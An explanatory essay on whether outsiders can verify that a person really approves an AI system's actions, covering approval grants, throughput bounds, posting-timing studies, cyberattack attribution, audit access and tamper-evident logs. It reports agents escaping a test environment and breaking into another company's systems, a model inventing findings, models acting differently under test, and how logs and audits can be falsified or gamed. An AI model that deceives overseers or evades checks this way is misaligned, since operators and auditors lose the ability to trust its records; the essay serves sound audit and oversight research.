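# Can outsiders verify who holds decision authority in an AI-enabled system?

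## What does it mean to hold decision authority, and what must a check show?

Decision authority over an AI system is the power to settle what the system does, such as which email it sends, which loan it refuses or which target it strikes. Companies, public agencies and armed forces let AI systems prepare or carry out such actions, and many say that a person still decides. Customers, courts, regulators and rival states may have to rely on that claim, and few can look inside the system. Whether they can still check the claim depends on what traces a human decision leaves and who controls those traces.

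*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small commercial example. A firm runs an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself as well as answering questions. The agent reads and summarises a folder of documents, and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The firm is the operator, meaning the company, agency or armed force that runs the system and makes the claim about it. An outsider is anyone who must judge the claim without full access, such as the client whose contract is in the folder, an auditor, or a court after a newspaper has obtained the contract.

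Engineers and lawyers use three terms for a person's role in such a system. With a human "in the loop," the system cannot act until a person approves, so the agent drafts the email and waits. With a human "on the loop," the agent sends emails by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop," the agent sends emails and nobody is in a position to intervene. The firm claims to have a human in the loop for every external email.

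In practice, people use "human in the loop" more loosely than this. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats such arrangements, defines the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", and a person can be involved in a decision without being able to block it. An operator could therefore use the phrase honestly in the loose sense while a customer understands it in the strict one. The strict sense is the better one to check because it implies something definite, that the system will not act without the person's approval.

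In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their economic model, a subordinate holds real authority when a poorly informed superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. If the subordinate is an AI agent, the firm's statement about who holds authority can be true of formal authority but false of real authority.

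Approval is also only one of several powers over an action. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a preprint from a security company, separates the proposal, the approval, the command, the attempt to execute it and the resulting change in the world. At the firm, the agent proposes an email, an employee named Alvarez approves it, the agent's software issues the command to send, and the mail gateway, the server that handles all outgoing mail, lets it through. An administrator who can switch off the approval step, or send from another account, can also make an email leave, though nobody would list that administrator as an approver.

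### Five parts of one claim

The firm's sentence sounds like a single fact. It contains at least five, and they call for different evidence.

| Part of the claim | What must be true at the firm | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every external email went through the approval step | A list of outgoing emails from a source that the agent and its team do not control |
| Authorised approver | A person with the right to approve gave the approval | A record that ties the approval to a person and a role |
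| Prior and specific approval | The approval came before sending and named this recipient and this document | A timed record of exactly what the person approved |
| Ability to refuse | The person had the information, time and power to refuse | Workloads, training, what the screen displays, what happens to people who refuse |
| Influence | The person's judgement affected what the firm sent | Refusals and corrections, and tests with bad proposals |

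If the gateway's list of outgoing emails matches the approval log one for one, that is good evidence of coverage. But the approvals could have come from Alvarez, a trainee with no right to give them, or a script. Zhao also points out that because the claim contains the word "every", one proven exception is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any exception.

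Even if Alvarez has the right to approve and did click "go ahead and send the documents", the click does not specify which documents or which recipient, and the agent might attach another file afterwards. Zhao therefore distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own chat window from a grant, which is a permission that a separate server issues, stating who approved which action and for how long. In Zhao's version of the firm's policy, the grant must exist before the email goes out and must name the recipient and the exact attachment. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so specific approval need not require a separate click for each file.

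Even a perfect grant would not show an outsider what Alvarez understood. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, says a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), about research teams, gives a similar list and adds the chance to ask for further checks. None of these appears in an approval record, and the grant can be the same whether Alvarez spent two seconds or twenty minutes on the approval.

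People can have the right to overrule a system without being able to do so in practice, as happened in Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. According to the European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had the authority to override the software, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An outsider who had read only the formal rules would have concluded that a human was in charge of each case.

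People who are able to refuse an output may still not let their own judgement affect the result. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The European Union document argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. That seems right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence that this has happened. If the agent at the firm is good at its job, Alvarez will approve nearly everything, with or without careful review. Careful review would make a difference when a proposal is bad, so some checks use a seeded test, which sends the reviewer a known bad proposal to see whether they refuse it.

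*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact criterion for influence. It models the person as a component that a program consults, and tests whether different answers from the person can lead to different outputs. If the person can only halt the program, the paper calls the arrangement "trivial monitoring". An approve-or-cancel button is trivial by that standard, because Alvarez can stop the email but cannot change it. This is arguably too strict for the firm's claim, since stopping the email can keep a confidential contract from leaving the firm, and Chiodo and colleagues themselves allow that a power to stop may matter a great deal for safety. But it is still right to ask whether the person's answer can change the outcome. If the agent resubmits each refused email until somebody clicks "approve", every answer leads to the same email, and the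 approver has no influence however conscientious the refusals were.

If Alvarez catches every planted error in a test, that is evidence of sound judgement about the emails that reach Alvarez, but it is no evidence about emails sent by another route.

### Three histories behind one email

An email with a contract attached could be approved in several ways. Alvarez might open the contract, check the recipient and approve. Alvarez might instead have already approved forty emails that morning and click without reading. Or a script might fill in the confirmation under Alvarez's account, with no person involved. In all three cases, the recipient gets the same email, the computers are the same, and the agent's log may contain the same line.

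This is the central difficulty, and studying the same material more carefully does not remove it. Zhao states the point logically, that if two histories leave identical records but the claim is true in only one, no sound rule using only those records can determine whether the claim is true. An outsider needs another observation that would differ between the two histories. For example, a record from a separate server might expose the script, but it would not distinguish the careful click from the reflexive one.

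Inspecting the equipment gives an outsider limited assurance, because an approval step is usually software that the operator can remove with an update after the inspector has left. Records have limits too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what decision records must contain, separates the form of a record from its truth. A program can check that the fields are present and consistent with each other, but a false record can pass every such check, and only evidence from outside the record can reveal that it is false. At the firm, the same team may run the agent and keep the log. Wu and colleagues treat control over an action and control over the official account of it as separate powers, and a cautious outsider will want to know whether one party holds both.

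### How much outsiders get to see

Outsiders have roughly three levels of access. At the lowest level, they see only behaviour: the emails that arrive, when they arrive, and how the system responds to test requests. At the middle level, the operator also gives them selected records, such as logs, approvals and written policies. At the highest level, they can enter the premises, watch Alvarez work, choose for themselves which cases to examine, and ask staff how many emails come in per hour and what happened the last time somebody refused one.

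*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scale of four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a system through its ordinary interface, with a limited set of company documents and some interviews. They take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect a gap between its documentation and its practice. The next level takes months and adds internal decision records, samples of logs and interviews across several departments. Auditors can find such gaps in the areas they examine, but cannot detect a sustained effort to conceal something. The top level is meant to catch deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale, and includes short-notice inspections and several independently selected audit teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible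 for now.

An outsider with little access can sometimes make up for it by testing more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits while varying the number of queries, the computing power and the depth of access to the audited model. For measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access was decisive. Both simulations used small models, and a model's internal workings differ from a firm's approval records, so the results apply to decision authority only by analogy. They still suggest that extra queries are a poor substitute for access when the operator may have doctored the evidence.

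Operators have real reasons to limit outsiders' access. Brundage and colleagues mention the leak or theft of valuable intellectual property, sabotage of security-critical assets, privacy law, and export controls that can bar foreign nationals from seeing some information. Even the lowest level of access carries a risk because, as Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders can use a model's answers to copy its abilities or extract its training data. The email firm's approval records name clients and documents, so an auditor who reads them all sees much of the information the approvals are meant to protect.

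Companies can also invoke the same reasons out of self-interest. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Both companies had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. When it does, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a redaction is justified or self-serving.

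Investigators who are allowed on site may also be restricted in what they can examine. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Although they had the highest level of physical access, these terms made the investigation closer to a review of selected records.

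### Hashes, signatures and hash chains

Three cryptographic tools let an operator commit itself to its records without handing all of them over.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same code, changed data give a different one, and the code does not reveal the data. The firm can give an auditor the hash of a contract today, and if a dispute arises next year the auditor can confirm that the contract produced in court is the same file, without having held a copy in the meantime. (Short, guessable data need extra care. If the only options are "yes" and "no", anyone can compute both codes and compare.)

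A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer uses a secret private key to sign a particular piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches that data. If someone uses Alvarez's private key to sign "send this contract to Smith", the signature won't match an instruction with a different contract or recipient. The check shows that somebody or something used the private key. It might have been Alvarez, a colleague at Alvarez's unlocked laptop, or a program with access to the key.

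A hash chain links the entries of a log, because each entry includes the hash of the one before. Here is a log of three emails, with invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, contract to Smith, approved by Alvarez | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20, invoice to Jones, approved by Alvarez | 7c1e | b05a |
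| 3 | 09:45, report to Lee, approved by Alvarez | b05a | 22f9 |

If someone later changes "Smith" to "Brown" in the first entry, its hash will no longer match the 7c1e recorded in the second entry. The forger can update the second entry, but that changes its hash and breaks the link to the third. Repairing the whole chain changes the final hash from 22f9. An auditor who recorded 22f9 before the change will notice, but to anyone without that record the chain will look intact, and the signatures will also be valid if the forger controls the signing key.

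Suppose the agent sent a fourth email at 09:30 and never logged it. All the codes would still match, all the signatures would still be valid, and 22f9 would still be the right final code. The chain is evidence of the log's integrity (nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them) but not of its completeness (the agent recorded every relevant event). It also doesn't show that the entries were true when the agent wrote them.

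## Can outside behaviour reveal whether a person or a machine decided?

Suppose a script at the email firm approves whatever Alvarez would have approved, after a similar delay. A client who sees only the firm's emails faces the identification problem, because nothing the client sends in will show whether Alvarez reads each email or the script approves it.

Any test the client runs turns observations into a verdict, "person" or "script". If each possible observation has the same probability whether Alvarez or the script decides, the test will return "person" equally often in both cases. A test that correctly identifies Alvarez 95% of the time will therefore also mistake the script for Alvarez 95% of the time. More data of the same sort won't help, because they are also equally probable either way.

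### Differences that leak out

In practice, people and programs rarely behave identically. People need time to read, and they sleep and take holidays. They mostly do one thing at a time, so ten different emails to ten clients in the same second suggest a program. A program on a timer acts at even intervals, which people seldom do. People and programs may also respond differently to odd cases. If a client asks the firm to send the contract "to the usual place", a person might telephone to ask where that is, while a simple script would fail or guess. This last clue is now much weaker, because a current language model can also ask what the client means.

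An outsider can sometimes use these clues to rule out a careful human review, because Alvarez cannot read a thirty-page contract in a tenth of a second. The clues can hardly ever rule out a machine, because a program can easily wait ninety seconds, keep office hours and vary its timing.

The channel through which an action arrives is weak evidence of whether a person or a machine decided on it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks. Some offers came through the website and others through a programming interface. Those sent through the interface did not necessarily come from an autonomous AI, because people can use it themselves and agent software may include a human in the loop. The study therefore looked for three further signs: bursts of posts, reused templates, and callback addresses, to which a server sends automatic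 notifications. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. A person pasting from a template could perhaps keep that up for a while, so the combination of signs is better evidence than the timing alone.

### The throughput bound

An outsider who can count decisions can calculate the most attention the average decision could have received. If *k* reviewers handle *N* decisions in *T* seconds, and each reviewer attends to one decision at a time, they have *kT* seconds of attention in total, so the average decision gets at most *kT/N* seconds. Some decisions may get more, but only if others get less.

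Suppose the email firm sends 2,400 external emails in an eight-hour day and has two approvers. Even if neither takes a break, they can spend an average of at most 24 seconds on each email (2 × 28,800 seconds / 2,400 emails). If the firm says that an approver spends at least two minutes on every email, the client can refute it, because at that rate the two approvers could review only 480 emails a day, a fifth of the total. In general, if a proper review takes *s* seconds, *k* reviewers working for *T* seconds can complete at most *kT/s* reviews.

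The client cannot refute the weaker claim that somebody clicked "approve" each time, since a click takes about a second. The client also cannot use the bound to confirm any claim. Even on a day with ten emails, when the two approvers have up to 96 minutes for each, a script might have approved all ten.

The client can use an incomplete count of the emails, because missing some makes *N* too small, which can only make the bound too generous to the firm. The number of approvers is harder to establish, because the firm supplies it and has a reason to exaggerate, although an auditor could ask for the approvers' names.

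There are also two ways to misapply the bound. If the firm's policy lets one approval cover several emails, *N* should count separate approvals rather than emails. Send times can also differ from review times. Alvarez may have spent all morning approving 200 emails and scheduled them to go out in the same minute.

### Timing on a forum for AI agents

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and admits only AI agents as members, let researchers try timing methods on a large scale. Its accounts were supposed to be machines, but outsiders suspected that people were behind them, which was the reverse of the email firm's problem. The suspicion was reasonable, because the security company Wiz found an exposed database showing that about 17,000 human accounts ran the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

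In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell from the intervals between posts whether a person or an agent had decided to post. Most agents on the Moltbook forum ran on OpenClaw, a program whose "heartbeat" wakes the agent at set intervals to check the forum and perhaps post. Li reasoned that an agent acting on its own would post fairly regularly, and that a person telling it to post would make the intervals less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. An account with intervals of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 hours has a coefficient of about 0.04. An account with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.4.

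Li collected 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks and analysed the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times. Li classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with one above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest were in between. The method could not classify the other 82% of accounts because they had posted too rarely.

Li had no list of which posts people had prompted, so he needed another way to check the labels. The forum had gone offline after the security breach, and its restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. (Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, though the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart.) Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the human-run accounts came back first,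 as one would expect if the labels were right.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return may indicate an attentive owner and be little evidence of who wrote the posts. Li also reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% in the first days after the restart, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before people did, which is the opposite explanation. The content of the posts provided no independent support either, since promotional language and similar markers were not significantly associated with timing. Li acknowledges, too, that a person could imitate a heartbeat by prompting an agent on a schedule.

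A second study of the same forum casts more doubt on irregular timing as a sign of human involvement. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period. The timing of 99 accounts was irregular by the coefficient of variation, but the researchers judged them to be automated because they acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. This pattern produces a high coefficient, just as a person's erratic habits do. The busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

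The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments and looked at a small, unusually busy group. Still, irregular timing cannot by itself identify a person. The expected rhythm is also uncertain. Li assumed at least four hours between heartbeats on the forum, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a check every 30 minutes and found that the forum changed its instructions to agents six times during their study. Such an update could change an account's timing without changing who was in charge of it.

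Speed is better evidence. Li mentions an account that posted 8,337 comments in about ten hours, which would give one person 4.3 seconds to read and answer each post. Thirty people sharing the account would have had about two minutes each, so even here the conclusion depends on *k*. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that posted 6,224 comments over eleven days, an average of one every two and a half minutes, day and night. The individual gaps are more revealing than the average, because 48% were under five seconds and some pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, appeared within thousandths of a second of each other. Nobody types that fast, though a program could post text that somebody had written earlier.

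Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI, part of the forum's safeguards against humans controlling agents' accounts. The agent's posts were mostly about trust between agents, which was close to the work its user had given it, building a security tool for agents. Even if a program wrote every word, a person had chosen much of its purpose, and the timestamps don't show that choice.

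### Who ran the cyberattack?

Investigators of cyberattacks have used similar reasoning. The best-known estimate is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The report says a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

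Anthropic based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns. At its peak, the campaign sustained several operations per second. A single supervisor would have had a fraction of a second for each, so by the throughput bound it is safe to conclude that nobody was approving them one at a time.

But that is weak evidence of who held authority over the campaign. According to the same report, the hackers chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, two to six hours of Claude's work were followed by five to twenty minutes of human review. The people did little of the work but made the most consequential decisions.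 They may have rubber-stamped Claude's recommendations, but that probably wouldn't have worked for long, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, and the hackers had to check its results.

The percentage is also hard to check. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so the total omits any planning or hacking done without it. The published report doesn't show how the figure was calculated, and it includes no log extracts or network addresses for other investigators to use. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, called the incident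 "a hybrid model" in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. That description fits Anthropic's own account of the approvals fairly well. The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. Doubts about Anthropic's motives are a reason to want data that others can examine, though they are not evidence about the hackers.

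A similar dispute followed in July 2026, when the security company Sysdig announced the first extortion operation that a language model had driven "end-to-end". The strongest evidence was the attacker's quick recovery from an error. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that an attempt to create a hidden administrator account failed, and 31 seconds later the attacker had diagnosed the fault, changed method and succeeded. The attack code also contained running explanations of its reasoning, which is typical of a language model. This is good evidence that a model was handling the technical work. However, a person had chosen the target, set up the servers and supplied the stolen credentials, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Silicon Canals.

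Wiz has since tried to list the signs of an AI agent at work, based on three real intrusions. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется*, summarises seven, including detailed explanations in scripts, self-correction, and continuous work at a varying pace. In one intrusion, the attackers took 602 distinct steps in four and a half hours, or one every 27 seconds, a pace that a small team of people could match. In another, a file compared its author's results with those of "another agent", which is much harder to explain without AI. Wiz cautions that the degree of autonomy varied and that some of its conclusions rest on indirect signs.

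The most far-reaching claim came in November 2026, when Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack with no human in the loop at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares widely used software before and after each security fix, infers the flaw, writes an attack and launches it automatically. Google's investigators could examine the attackers' code and victim data on one of their servers, as well as the timing of the attacks. The code is better evidence of automation than speed is, because it shows that the system launches attacks without waiting for anyone. Even so, somebody wrote a configuration file telling the system's user where to enter access keys, and a person decided to switch the system on. The difference between carrying out an attack and ordering it also complicates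 attempts to interpret a drone's behaviour over a battlefield.

### How much can clean trials show?

An outsider who can run tests, rather than only watch, might check whether the email system ever acts without approval. Suppose the client and the firm agree on a trial in which the agent prepares an email to the client, Alvarez withholds approval, and the client waits to see whether it arrives. This tests the system, whereas a seeded test would test Alvarez. If none of 300 such emails arrives, the firm might reasonably find the result encouraging.

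Even if every trial is clean, the system may still send some emails without approval. Let *p* be the true share of emails that it would send this way. The chance that one random trial is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this second chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

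With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the firm sends 100,000 emails a year, the result is still compatible with 1,000 of them leaving without approval. Lowering that number to 10 would take 30,000 clean trials. If the system skipped approval for 100 of the 100,000 emails, 300 random trials would catch none of them about 74% of the time.

These numbers also hold only if the trials resemble real use. If approvals fail only when the mail server is overloaded at the end of the month, 300 trials on a quiet Tuesday provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence. If the firm picks the test cases, the bound applies at best to cases like those. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

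### Is the tested system the one in use?

Even a large, well-designed trial is evidence only about the system the outsider tested. Researchers have studied this problem in a simpler setting, where a customer pays for access to one AI model and the provider may secretly supply another, usually a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says a provider might do this to save money or to cope with heavy demand. It also describes how the provider could defeat a check, either by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the advertised model, or by mixing answers from both models so that the difference is hard to see.

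An auditor can detect a substitution by comparing the provider's answers with answers from a copy of the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this for models that anyone can download. The auditor scores the provider's answer to a question, scores many answers from the auditor's own copy, and notes where the provider's answer ranks among them. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so the models probably differ if some ranks turn up too often over many questions. One test case was a provider that mixed in answers from a compressed version of Google's Gemma model, a much subtler change than swapping in an unrelated model. Conspicuous test questions are a risk, according to the study, because a dishonest provider could spot them and route them to the genuine model.

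*KBF* (2026) covers resellers, which pass customers' requests to a model that another company runs. Its method identifies models by the boundary of what they know, and compares the reseller's service with the official one. Across 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. If these are treated as random trials, the sampling limit gives an upper bound of about 2% on missed substitutions, but about 17% on false alarms. An auditor should therefore repeat the test before accusing a reseller of fraud.

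These methods work because the auditor has a genuine copy to compare against. No such reference exists for how the firm's emails would read if Alvarez had read the contract carefully. The firm could also switch off the approval step and leave the model unchanged, and even a perfect substitution test would detect no difference. But the tricks for evading these methods would also work here. A dishonest firm could require approval only for requests that look like an audit.

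Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access. Black-box tests provide concrete evidence about a specific system, work whatever is inside it, and are easy to repeat. The paper even says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the operator gives the auditor the same system, in the same configuration, as everyone else. Some providers may not, which is why the substitution research exists.

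*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than query a model and observe its outputs. It distinguishes "white-box" access to the model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company built and deployed it, such as code, documentation and internal test results. White-box access lets auditors attack and interpret the model more thoroughly, but it would not help much with the email firm, because the approval step is not part of the model. An auditor there would learn more from outside-the-box access, starting with the mail gateway's settings and the list of people who can change them.

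## Can an outsider trust the operator's own log?

An auditor with access to the email firm's records will probably start with the agent's log. But the claim "a person approves every external email" gives the auditor little idea what to look for, because it names no period and does not define approval. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to settle it, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The claim must also name who writes each record, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records. By this standard, "our agent is safe" is not auditable, whatever the log contains. Zhao adapts the standard from professional assurance work, in which practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

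An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the records capture every action within its scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

Zhao rewrites the firm's sentence to fit this definition. The new claim is that, during March 2026, the agent emailed no attachment outside the firm in breach of version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the policy from the earlier example, a signed-in person must first approve a grant for the exact recipient and attachment, with the attachment identified by its hash. Three records bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs the deliveries. The firm's identity team looks after the authorisation server,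 and the IT department looks after the mail gateway.

The new claim is easier to check partly because it covers less. If the agent pastes a contract into the body of an email, P-7 does not apply. A client who hears that an auditor supported the new claim should therefore compare that claim with the sentence in the firm's advertising.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao works through five situations the auditor might face, using records invented for teaching.

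| Evidence | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Settings only | Not supplied | Not supplied | Not supplied | Claim undecidable |
| B. Email of 4 March | Names a recipient, an attachment hash and a grant | Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash | Delivery at 10:02:15 to the same recipient, with a matching hash | This email complied |
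| C. Email of 6 March | Contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat window, but no grant | Complete, with no grant for this email | Delivery to a press address, with a matching hash | This email broke P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
| D. An email with a missing field | Names no grant, and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records | Lost for that hour in a storage migration | Lists deliveries, not grants | This email is undecidable |
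| E. An extra email | Three emails, with valid signatures and an intact hash chain | No grant for a fourth email | Four emails from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable |

In state A, the settings show that the agent may email any address and that an approval step exists, but not what the agent sent in March. In state B, three separately written records match, which is good evidence about one email, but the auditor would have to repeat the comparison for every other delivery that month.

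In State C, the agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez's account, and Alvarez may well have clicked it. The missing grant shows that the email broke P-7, but not that nobody approved the email. The client's only evidence that a person agreed to send the contract to a newspaper is an entry the agent wrote.

The server's log is complete in C but is missing an hour of records in D. Neither case has a surviving record of a grant, but in D a grant may have existed and disappeared with the lost records. Zhao would call it an error to report a violation in D, and would report the lost records separately as a record-keeping failure.

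That is fair to an honest firm with a faulty disk, but it gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose its records. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record has a gap, and leaves the question open. A client could settle it in advance with a contract under which any email without a surviving grant counts as a violation. The firm would then be liable for accidental losses too, but it is the party that can prevent them.

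In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The claim covers only emails the agent sent, so the auditor needs another record, such as one showing which program connected to the gateway.

Even a large log can lack a field that the auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the framework that Zhao extends, proves that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, no number of entries can settle whether the agent complied. If the grants did not record attachment hashes, for example, the auditor could never check P-7. Zhao found the same kind of gap in a draft internet standard for identifying AI agents, whose minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. The European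 Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Why the agent's log cannot support the claim

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, and it lists two emails, each with a valid grant. Consider two histories that could have produced it:

1. The agent sent those two emails and nothing else. The claim is true.
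2. The agent sent those two emails and a third without a grant, and left the third out of the log. The claim is false.

The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong. The same argument works for a log of any length, because there could always be one more email that the agent did not record.

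Signatures and hash chains do not affect the proof, since the agent signs and chains the same two entries in both histories. Having an outside party hold the final hash does not help either, because that hash is also identical. Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on a scale from no protection to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed logs. They measure coverage separately because a log can reach the top of that scale and still omit the email that matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident system that also anchors its records on a blockchain, but it lists completeness as a non-goal.

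The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories if it is accurate and every external email has to pass through the gateway. It lists two emails in the first history and three in the second. If it lists three, the auditor can look for the third grant in the authorisation server's log. If that log is complete and the grant is missing, the auditor can contradict the claim.

The claim is therefore easier to refute than to support. To refute it, the auditor needs one email that the agent certainly sent and a grant log that is complete for the period in which someone could have approved that email. Supporting the claim means accounting for every email the agent sent in March, because even one unmatched email in 10,000 could be a violation. The auditor needs a list of those emails, a matching grant for each, and good reason to believe that no email could be sent without appearing on the list.

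A client may not need proof that every email had a valid grant. If the gateway's list is complete, an auditor can check a random sample of 300 emails from it. If all 300 have valid grants, the 3/*n* rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share of emails without one. Sampling the agent's log can't establish this bound, because the sample can't include emails the log leaves out.

The proofs rely on Zhao's simplified model of dishonesty, in which the agent and its team may omit actions but never record one that did not happen, and the independent writers are always accurate. Real software might break either assumption, so evidence about how real logs behave is useful.

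### What happened when researchers falsified logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for coding agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and also writes the log. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness wrote it, and the other 13 kept no such log. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. The study did not cover closed products such as Claude Code, some of which may do better.

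The researchers then made one harness, aider, write a false log with a hash chain over it. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a made-up paragraph in which the model reported that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as one would expect, since the harness falsified the log as it wrote it.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log from its content. They changed one item in each of 115 logs and showed the altered and original versions, separately, to three AI models and a panel of people.

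| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five honest logs as altered. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered version even with both side by side, so readers would probably detect cruder changes more often. But an operator with something to hide has good reason to make its changes hard to detect.

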